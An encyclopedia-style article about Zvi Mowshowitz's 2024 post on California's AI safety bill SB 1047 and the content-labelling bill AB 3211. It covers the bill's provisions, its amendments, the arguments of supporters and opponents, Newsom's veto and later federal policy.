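# Zvi Mowshowitz's "SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211"

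## The post and the two California bills

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. "SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211" is a blog post that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 27 August 2024, a day before the decisive Assembly vote. It collects what companies, newspapers, investors and researchers had said for and against the bill, then revisits AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. Mowshowitz wanted SB 1047 to pass and AB 3211 to fail.

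Mowshowitz writes a newsletter with long weekly round-ups of AI news, and people on both sides of the SB 1047 debate read it. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, referred readers to the newsletter for the details of the bill. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an article sceptical of the bill from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described Mowshowitz's analysis as fundamentally flawed but counted him among the bill's influential supporters.

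With the legislative session about to end and most of the major players on record, Mowshowitz wanted to collect their positions in one place before writing less about the subject. He starts with two newspaper editorials, moves on to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), its rival Anthropic and Elon Musk, and then covers investors and individual researchers before the postscript on AB 3211. He does not argue the merits of SB 1047 again, relying instead on his much longer *Guide to SB 1047* of 20 August, which summarises the bill, goes through it clause by clause and answers some thirty objections. There he called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get."

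AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required AI-generated content to carry provenance data, a machine-readable record of where the content came from and any changes made to it. Large platforms would have had to show users that record. The bill was still awaiting a final vote on the California Senate's (2024) list for 31 August, and KQED reported in *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* that it did not pass.

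### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have had developers estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but apart from inflation adjustments, only a new law could have changed the dollar figure. Because computing gets cheaper, Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost well under $100 million by 2027. The dollar figure would determine which models were covered, and the agency could only have narrowed the bill's reach. He mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people felt confident that the state could not lower the threshold.

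The harms in view were "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

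Before training began, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity in place, build the ability to shut the model down, and adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP), a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan had to describe the tests the developer would run, the safeguards it would use, the conditions that would trigger a shutdown and how the plan could change, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to follow the plan, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish it. It could redact the published version to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, but the state's Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

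Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. A senior executive would also have signed an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

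Developers had a tighter deadline for safety incidents, which they had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make it work) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The shutdown duty covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled, so developers of open-weight models did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Critics nevertheless said that these developers could never comply, since nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's machine. Mowshowitz regards this limit as a special and potentially dangerous exemption for open models.

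The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and it applied even if the dangerous model fell below the bill's thresholds. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

SB 1047 also set duties for companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off their access. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

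### Reasonable care and the penalties

Nearly all the developer's duties were judged by "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances. It does not require proof that nothing will go wrong. Courts apply the standard after hearing evidence, and SB 1047 required them to consider the quality of the SSP, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

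In its textbook form, the standard requires a precaution when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. AEI's article argued that this breaks down for catastrophes. If the loss is $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and the probability is 10%, any precaution costing up to $10 trillion becomes reasonable. The article acknowledged that no court would see that case, because nobody would be left to sue. For harms that could reach a court, the sums look ordinary. A 1% chance of $500 million in damage justifies spending up to $5 million on prevention, which is small compared with the cost of a $100 million training run.

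People harmed by a company's negligence can already sue under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. SB 1047 kept that right and mainly added evidence, since a plaintiff could compare the developer's conduct with its own published plan. It also let the Attorney General sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) in addition to any damages. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $150 million to train, the maximums would be $15 million and $45 million.

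If there was no harm or imminent danger, the main remedy was injunctive relief, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Lawyers and lobbyists call action at that stage "pre-harm enforcement", and how much of it to allow became one of the main disputes over the bill.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on new data. If one company trains a model for $150 million, using more than 10^26 operations, and a second firm then fine-tunes it for $4 million, the original developer remains responsible on Mowshowitz's reading. Its SSP must already have covered what others might do with the model. It could face a penalty if its own lack of reasonable care helped cause a disaster, but it would not be liable merely because someone misused the fine-tuned version.

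If the second firm instead spends $12 million, it passes the bill's $10 million threshold, but the fine-tuning must also use at least 3×10^25 operations. If it does, the second firm becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on the full set of duties, starting with an SSP. If it uses fewer operations, responsibility stays with the original developer.

The second condition mattered in 2024. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, $12 million buys only 1.2×10^25. The second firm would take over responsibility only once the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $40 million or less.

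The drafting here is poor. The final text defines a fine-tuned "derivative", for which the original developer remains responsible, as one that uses no more than the compute threshold and costs *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this makes the $4 million version neither a derivative nor a new covered model, so nobody is responsible for it. The drafters can hardly have meant that. The bill also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, which favours Mowshowitz's simpler rule.

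### The August amendments

Much of this was new when Mowshowitz wrote. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with large changes, many of them along lines that Anthropic had suggested. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and the list of changes in Mowshowitz's guide show the main ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
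| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; reports go to the Attorney General |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for actual harm or imminent risk |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The committee also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and dropped a rule that would have required computing providers to charge uniform, public prices. The amended bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, expanded from five seats to nine, to approve audit rules and non-binding guidance.

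Some of the deleted provisions had sounded worse than they were. Mowshowitz says opponents were wrong to read "reasonable assurance" as proof of safety. Some also feared that the perjury clause would send people to prison for honest mistakes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that doctors sign medical leave forms under the same penalty.

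The loss of the division and of most early fines weakened the bill more. Campaigners for AI transparency, writing in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, said that the tech lobby had left the bill toothless. Mowshowitz also found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a disaster. He thought the risks justified a stronger bill, and that its extra benefits would still have been well worth the extra costs. He still supported the weaker bill because its costs had fallen dramatically, which in his view made it more clearly a net gain, and because it kept the part he valued most, which was letting the public see the developers' safety plans.

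### From introduction to veto

According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 and legislators amended it ten times. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The last amendments, on 22 August, appear from LexBlog's account to have changed only the make-up of the board, so the guide from two days earlier still describes the bill that went to a vote. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate then had to approve the Assembly's changes, a step called concurrence, and did so 30–9 the next day.

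The decision then fell to Governor Newsom. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #78*, one of his August round-ups, that California's legislature never overrides a veto, so the governor's decision would be final. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, criticizing its focus on the largest models, and it did not become law.

### Reading the whole bill

Whatever authority Mowshowitz has on these bills comes from having read them, a practice he calls RTFB, for "read the bill" with an expletive added. He quotes a clause, puts it in plain English, asks what a company would have to do to comply, and then shortens the result enough for a busy reader to remember.

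He had done the same with AB 3211 earlier that summer. After the policy researcher Dean Ball warned about it, Mowshowitz went through the bill's text in *RTFB California's AB 3211* and decided that the critics had, if anything, understated the problem. Because the Assembly had passed the bill unanimously, he concluded that a lopsided vote in Sacramento is little evidence of whether a bill is good, which is equally true of the 32–1 vote for SB 1047.

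In the August post, Mowshowitz judges others by whether they have read the bill closely. He observes that neither newspaper worried about the details of SB 1047, not even the *Los Angeles Times*, which agreed with him. He complains that OpenAI's four-page letter of opposition names no provision that would do damage. He credits the researcher Lawrence Chan, who read the text and found it light. This is a fair test for claims about what a bill requires, and many of the loudest claims about SB 1047 concerned things that were never in it or that amendments had already removed. But reading bills this closely is slow, and Mowshowitz admits that he covered two of the dozens of AI bills California had that year.

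Mowshowitz's short summary of SB 1047 misstates parts of the bill. It says that developers must publish the results of their safety tests, but the bill would have required them to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It also ties fines to critical harms, though under the bill a violation that caused any death, injury or property damage would have been enough. His longer, clause-by-clause summary describes the record-keeping requirement correctly and quotes the provision on fines in full.

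Reading the text cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz acknowledges this at the end of the guide, where he says the best reason to oppose the bill would be a belief that future models pose essentially no risk of one.

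## The case against SB 1047 and Mowshowitz's replies

Few of the bill's opponents argued that there was no risk. OpenAI agreed that frontier models, the most capable ones, should be developed safely, but objected to California setting the rules. Others wanted evidence of the danger first, or objected to particular clauses.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them and can deal with other governments. It said that few people understand these risks, and that states competing with Washington to hire those people would spread the expertise too thin. Decisions about open-weight models also involve export controls and investment rules, which OpenAI thought federal authorities manage best. It added that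 the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but it saw a role for states in narrower matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data centres.

Mowshowitz thought the letter's one real criticism was that AI should be regulated by federal law, a point that would have fit in a tweet. He agreed that a federal law would be best, but he did not expect Congress to pass one soon, whoever won the 2024 presidential election. If Congress did pass one, it could supersede California's. Aaronson gave the same answer and added that a California law would be enough in practice, because virtually every AI company is based in the state or does business there.

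Mowshowitz then asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047 as a federal law, with federal agencies and the Justice Department in charge and everything else unchanged. If not, he wrote, the one concrete objection it had given was not its real objection.

Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI criticized no specific provision in its letter is very nearly right. OpenAI named three parts of the bill: the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General, and the Board of Frontier Models. It objected that a state would be running them. It did not object to the required contents of a protocol, the audits, or the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

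Mowshowitz was less fair in saying that OpenAI didn't explain how any of the harm it predicted would happen. It did give one explanation, competition for scarce experts, though a nine-member board would have needed very few of them.

Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's claim that companies would leave California holds. OpenAI relied on a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 7 August, before the main amendments. Lofgren's evidence was that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules, but withholding a product from a market is different from moving a company's offices. Mowshowitz argued in his guide that a startup would gain nothing by moving, because a model cannot be open in Texas and closed in California.

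### Known facts or forecasts

Dean Ball had opposed SB 1047 since its first draft. In *SB 1047 is Amended* he asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. He thought everyone knew that computing would be worse today with such a law. He accepted that AI might be different, and that if it became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of dealing with it. But he did not think this had happened yet, and wrote that "public policy should react to known facts."

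He also had objections to the text:

- The Board's guidance was voluntary on paper but would harden into rules.
- Courts would have to decide what counts as "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, when users can trick nearly any model into giving some.
- Developers might have to show the state test results that the federal government considers classified.
- The yearly statement to the Attorney General would make developers of open models put their own weaknesses in writing, for later use against them.
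- Making a model safer can make it less useful, and the bill did not mention the trade-off.

Mowshowitz answered in *AI #78* that Ball would have opposed any similar California bill, however well designed, because of his political philosophy and his view that the risks were not imminent. He called this position defensible. But he thought Ball was mistaken about trade-offs, since reasonable care already involves weighing drawbacks against benefits. The Macintosh comparison also fails under this standard, because it would not have made developers liable for every major harm done with their models.

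Ball's worry about classified material was more serious. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so California could not have forced a developer to break federal secrecy rules. But the developer would have had to work out what those rules allowed it to disclose.

Their main disagreement was about timing. Mowshowitz wrote in the guide that the large labs expected human-level AI within three to five years, and that with exponential growth one can only act too early or too late. That argument alone would justify regulating almost anything that grows quickly. His better argument was that the bill would have made developers publish their safety plans and risk assessments. Without that information, the public would not know what was happening, and it would always seem too early to act. This is a good reply to someone who wants policy to be based on facts, because disclosure would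 provide them. It does less to justify the bill's penalties or its rules for computing providers.

Ball later suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, with separate proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Mowshowitz was somewhat sympathetic to separating the provisions on computing providers, but thought the other parts reinforced each other.

Lofgren also wanted more evidence. On 19 August, after the amendments, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that the tests and standards the bill depended on were still badly underdeveloped (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They thought the government should prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical materials and equipment. They wanted lawmakers to concentrate on harms already happening, such as scams and non-consensual pornography, and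 they feared that the bill would push developers away from open models. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, so they did not object in general to the state going first.

Lofgren put out a shorter list of criticisms at about the same time, arguing that there was little evidence for the bill, that its thresholds were arbitrary, that it would hurt open-source development and that weapons risks were a federal matter. Mowshowitz replied that if catastrophe really was so unlikely, reasonable care would demand almost nothing of developers. This is true of the safeguards themselves, but a developer would have had to write the plan, keep the records and pay for the audit however small the risk. On cost, he cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would cost less than $500,000, which is half a percent of a $100 million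 training run.

Mowshowitz also complained that Lofgren did not say what changes would satisfy her, but her letter with Eshoo was more forthcoming than that. They supported the whistleblower protections and the planned public computing cluster, and welcomed the new public reporting requirements. Mowshowitz prized that openness too, so they were closer on this than either side's rhetoric suggested. He had no specific answer to their proposal to control the physical materials, though that proposal would do nothing about cyberattacks, which were also among the bill's critical harms.

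By Mowshowitz's account, *The Economist* called the belief in catastrophic harm "quasi-religious" in an editorial and preferred rules for everyday harms. He objected that the paper gave no argument for the label. The trade group NetChoice and its allies did argue against the belief in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They pointed out that nobody had yet used a large AI model to cause mass casualties, and cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

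The first point was true, but it cannot settle whether to guard against a first case. The second was irrelevant to much of the bill, because a person can misuse a model that never learns on its own. Mowshowitz noted that the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, seemed to have cost more than $500 million. AI did not cause that failure, but it shows that losses on the bill's scale do happen.

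### The investors and the charge of disinformation

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, set out the investors' case in legal detail in a letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The August amendments addressed much of that case, including its objections to the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and the lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning.

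Some of the letter's arguments still applied to the final bill. The firm objected that SB 1047 would have regulated developers before they released anything, whereas regulators usually step in when a company sells a technology to the public. It also argued that if a court ordered a model shut down, every startup that had built a product on it would lose access. Its constitutional objection was that a state may not burden trade between states out of proportion to the local benefit. Mowshowitz's August post does not address this objection. The firm weakened it by also saying that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, in which case the bill would have burdened the rest of the country less.

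The letter was weakest on which companies the bill covered. It said that AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its examples were startups that had *raised* that much. It also warned that at least three models already exceeded the threshold of 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but the letter compared it with the computing used to train models such as Llama 3.1 from scratch.

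Beyond errors of this kind, Mowshowitz alleged a "systematic well-funded disinformation campaign from a16z and others", and in the guide he accused a16z and Meta of leading an effort to spread claims they knew to be false. As evidence, he cited the number of claims about things that were not in the bill, and the impression of mass opposition to a bill that most Californians supported. In a later poll, which Ball had helped to word, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, though Mowshowitz accepted that few voters had thought much about the subject. He added that a16z was the main funder of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose criticism Nancy Pelosi cited when she opposed the bill.

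He also described pressure on people who disagreed with the bill's opponents. After Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, one prominent opponent called for a boycott of the company. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" the company was.

The firm rejected Wiener's accusation of fearmongering, saying it was raising substantive concerns based on a plain reading of the text.

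Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which came from outside the campaign, found that opponents had misrepresented the bill's safety standard, the meaning of perjury and which developers the bill covered. Y Combinator, for example, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Opponents also claimed that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, and Brookings thought the text had been ambiguous on this point. Andreessen Horowitz had read the rule as covering models outside a developer's control, and the drafters later added words to exclude such models.

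Opponents spread false claims, some of them after being corrected. It is much harder to establish whether they knew the claims were false, and Mowshowitz's account contains evidence for both possibilities. He wrote that the same opponents misunderstood the bill so badly that they got rid of an exemption that could only have helped developers, which sounds more like confusion than deceit.

### Newsom's veto

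Both sides lobbied so hard that Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in a computing journal. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

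He then rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with anyone who said California had no role in regulating the national security side of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he asked for a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, which was much closer to Lofgren's position.

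Lofgren praised the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), but repeated that the issue should be handled at the federal level. Ball called the veto wise in *What Comes After SB 1047?* because the bill tried to do too much at once. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, although Newsom had just criticized the bill for not covering small models.

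Mowshowitz answered Newsom's veto message line by line on 1 October 2024. He did not believe the stated reason, that the bill left out small models. Weeks earlier Newsom had said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered small models would have been even less likely to get his signature. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying, presidential ambition or a real fear of harming the industry, but said he could not tell which.

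Mowshowitz argued that rules about use cannot prevent catastrophes. A general-purpose model can be used for any task, nobody can control what people do with it once its weights are public, and a terrorist would ignore a list of permitted uses. He also warned the bill's opponents that they would like use-based rules even less. Such rules would apply to every business that used AI, including the small ones SB 1047 had exempted, and would often ban things outright instead of requiring reasonable care. Ball shared this fear, pointing out that California already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI.

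Mowshowitz was right about deliberate misuse, since the people most likely to cause a disaster are the least likely to obey rules on how models are used. But he dismissed the point about small models too quickly. His own guide had listed as a fair concern that falling prices and better algorithms would let capable models fall below the $100 million threshold. Newsom had found a real gap in the bill, but that was a reason to add to it later, and his veto left large models uncovered too.

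Mowshowitz also looked at the stock market. On 17 September, after Newsom's "chilling effect" remarks, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but technology shares hardly moved. They also moved little on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that investors had never expected the bill to seriously damage AI, because anything that slowed the whole industry would have hurt the chipmaker Nvidia. This is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence about the effect on startups, which have no public share price.

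### Congress, the White House and the states since the veto

Mowshowitz's forecast about Congress has held. After the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that California's legislature had managed something Congress had not. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

The federal efforts OpenAI had cited as signs of progress did not last either. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, as Mowshowitz had warned he might. The three bills OpenAI had endorsed expired that month with the old Congress.

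Republicans in Washington put more effort into stopping the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. An attempt to use the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the interstate trade grounds that a16z had raised against SB 1047. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remained in force unless a court or Congress overturned them.

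Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the executive branch began that year to supervise frontier models without a new law. A June order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

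These events partly support OpenAI's argument. The federal government has powers over security and exports that no state has, and it used them quickly. But OpenAI had also promised that federal policy would bring "clarity and certainty", and it has brought little of either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about how the arrangement works. SB 1047 would at least have let the public see the developers' safety plans.

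OpenAI's position on state AI laws softened during 2025. In March it asked the White House to override state AI rules and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. By August it was asking Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. When Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law, in September, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal policy. OpenAI did not ask in any of these statements for the binding federal version of SB 1047 that Mowshowitz had challenged it to support.

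## Qualified support for SB 1047 and the dispute over enforcement before harm

On 21 August 2024, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener against SB 1047, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom, leaning slightly in favor of it. Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Chief executive Dario Amodei signed the letter, and co-founder Jack Clark said it was not an endorsement. The letter still damaged the case of opponents who had predicted disaster for AI developers, because a developer that the bill would have covered now said the burden of complying was probably manageable.

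### What Anthropic liked and what worried it

Anthropic saw three benefits in the bill. First, it would make every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. Several companies already had plans, but some had none, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. Second, the bill clarified that a developer could share liability for a foreseeable disaster that someone else caused with its model, and it tied that liability to the quality of the developer's plan. Third, Anthropic expected both provisions to push companies to fund research on reducing risk, instead of spending only on more capable models.

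Anthropic's main worry was enforcement before harm, which the August amendments had narrowed but not removed. A state agency could still set binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. An auditor might therefore decide whether a company's precautions were good enough before anything had gone wrong. The Attorney General could also still seek a court order before any harm, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic's letter listed three complaints that the amendments had not addressed: the customer checks for computing providers, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that the company considered open to abuse. Mowshowitz's summary of the letter mentions only the customer checks.

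Anthropic thought that some AI rules were urgent because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, but that the methods for preventing it were changing as fast as the models. It wanted adaptable rules, which could require a safety process without dictating its contents, or rely on outside auditors or financial incentives. It thought detailed rules like those for aircraft might make more sense in two or three years, once the industry had settled on good practices. Like Mowshowitz, Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one in time.

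Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's desire for adaptable rules was hard to reconcile with its deep suspicion of how officials would use their discretion, since adaptable rules leave decisions to someone. He thought SB 1047 was about as flexible as a law could be while remaining this hard to abuse. Anthropic's preferred methods avoid some of the difficulty by leaving most decisions to the companies, but that works only if the companies have good reasons to decide well.

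### How much of its request Anthropic got

Anthropic had been less supportive a month earlier. On 23 July it sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 3211 and chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as it stood, and promised support only if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz counted fifteen requests, six major and nine minor, and scored the amended bill against each:

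| | Major requests | Minor requests |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care; abolish the Frontier Model Division; drop uniform pricing | Less exacting test procedures; no accidental bar on outside testing; no perjury clause; an exclusion for military use; publication of a redacted plan |
| Partly met | Narrow pre-harm enforcement; narrow the whistleblower protections | Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules; a higher threshold for fine-tuned models; secure storage of dangerous model weights instead of deletion |
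| Refused | Drop customer checks by computing providers | Allow 15 days to report incidents |

Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original bill and its own version. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic got at least 75% of what it wanted, weighted by importance.

Both figures can come from the same scorecard. Eight of the fifteen requests were fully met, which is 53%. Counting each of the five partial concessions as half raises the total to 70%, and counting each as two-thirds raises it to 76%.

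Mowshowitz scored some of the requests generously, however. He counted the whistleblower request as mostly met, but Anthropic listed it as unaddressed, and the final bill still protected contractors. Along with the military exclusion, Anthropic had asked legislators to delete a vague catch-all from the list of critical harms, but they kept it. The final bill also still called for repeatable tests. If the whistleblower request is counted as refused and the other two as partly met, the totals are six met, six partly met and three refused. The share of requests met is then 40% counting only full concessions, or 60% counting each partial one as half.

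By count, "halfway" was fair. Mowshowitz's higher figure depends on giving some changes more weight, which is reasonable because Anthropic had won most of what it asked for on the agency and on early penalties, the two subjects it had complained about most. He also explained that Anthropic lost on the reporting deadline because companies already had 72 hours to report cybersecurity incidents, and nobody had shown why AI incidents should be different.

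### Deterrence or prevention

In July 2024 the bill still allowed penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought such penalties might suit a mature industry, but not one in which good practice was still a research question. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan much like the ones the bill required. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that legislators and a new agency with no experience of building such models could easily get the rules wrong, and companies would then spend money on compliance that made nobody safer.

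Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own plan, and the state would not judge the contents. If a catastrophe occurred and a defect in the plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them, because a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Courts do not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for an attack planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. Developers know their own models best, and the risk of liability would give them a reason to use that knowledge. A developer that thought the danger imaginary could do nothing, but it would risk being held liable if it was wrong.

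Mowshowitz was baffled that a company that took existential risk seriously would want enforcement to wait until harm had occurred. Liability deters only if someone survives to sue and the company still has money to pay. A company might therefore gamble that nothing would go wrong, knowing it could drag out any lawsuit for years if something did.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Its shareholders would lose money by spending $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent ten times that much expected damage. This gap widens with the size of the possible disaster, so deterrence is weakest against the catastrophes that the bill was meant to prevent.

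Anthropic could answer that early enforcement helps only if officials can recognise dangerous conduct in advance. That is a strong objection to an agency setting detailed technical rules, but the amendments had already removed the agency. It is weaker against a court order under the reasonable care standard, because a judge would not need to design a safety programme. The judge could compare the developer's plan with its competitors' plans and stop conduct that fell far below them.

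Mowshowitz also exaggerated Anthropic's position when he described it as terrified of "absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement". The July letter accepted early enforcement in three situations:

- a developer failed to write, publish or carry out a plan;
- it made materially false statements about the plan;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

This left out the developer that writes a weak plan, describes it honestly and follows it. Anthropic recognized this gap by August, when it told Newsom that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It suggested closing the gap with stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules. Private regulators and insurers could act before a disaster, since an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. SB 1047 contained neither, so its main tool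 for this case was the injunction that Anthropic distrusted.

### Reluctant supporters and disappointed ones

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, said on 26 August that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, suggested that Musk had left California and now wanted to hurt the state, although xAI was still based there. Mowshowitz thought Musk was sincere, because Musk had warned about AI for years and expected his statement to upset people. But he thought the policy analyst Adam Thierer had a good point in asking why someone who considered AI an existential threat was hiring so many engineers to build it.

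The *Los Angeles Times* endorsed the bill because it did not expect the federal government to act. The economist Samuel Hammond had thought earlier versions went too far, but he called the amended version a "very reasonable bill". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, did not fully support the bill but said that successive changes had dealt with his two main concerns. He had feared that a fixed computing threshold would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown rule might amount to a ban on open-source AI.

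The call to boycott Anthropic drew more than 600,000 views. Its author claimed that the bill was an Anthropic plot, which is hard to reconcile with the company's refusal to support it in July. Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, found the hostility uncomfortable and warned his own side about purity spirals, in which members of a group compete to prove their loyalty.

Other people accepted the bill because they thought it would do almost nothing. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, had opposed it because he did not want anything to slow AI down. He then decided that it was a "no op", a programmer's term for an instruction with no effect, and that it might reassure worried people enough to prevent a worse law. He would still have opposed it if it had done anything. Mowshowitz objected that this position rules out weighing benefits against drawbacks, since under it no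 gain in safety could justify any delay.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, believed that a law like SB 1047, if passed two years earlier, would have prevented all the AI progress since. But few if any models had yet crossed the bill's cost threshold.

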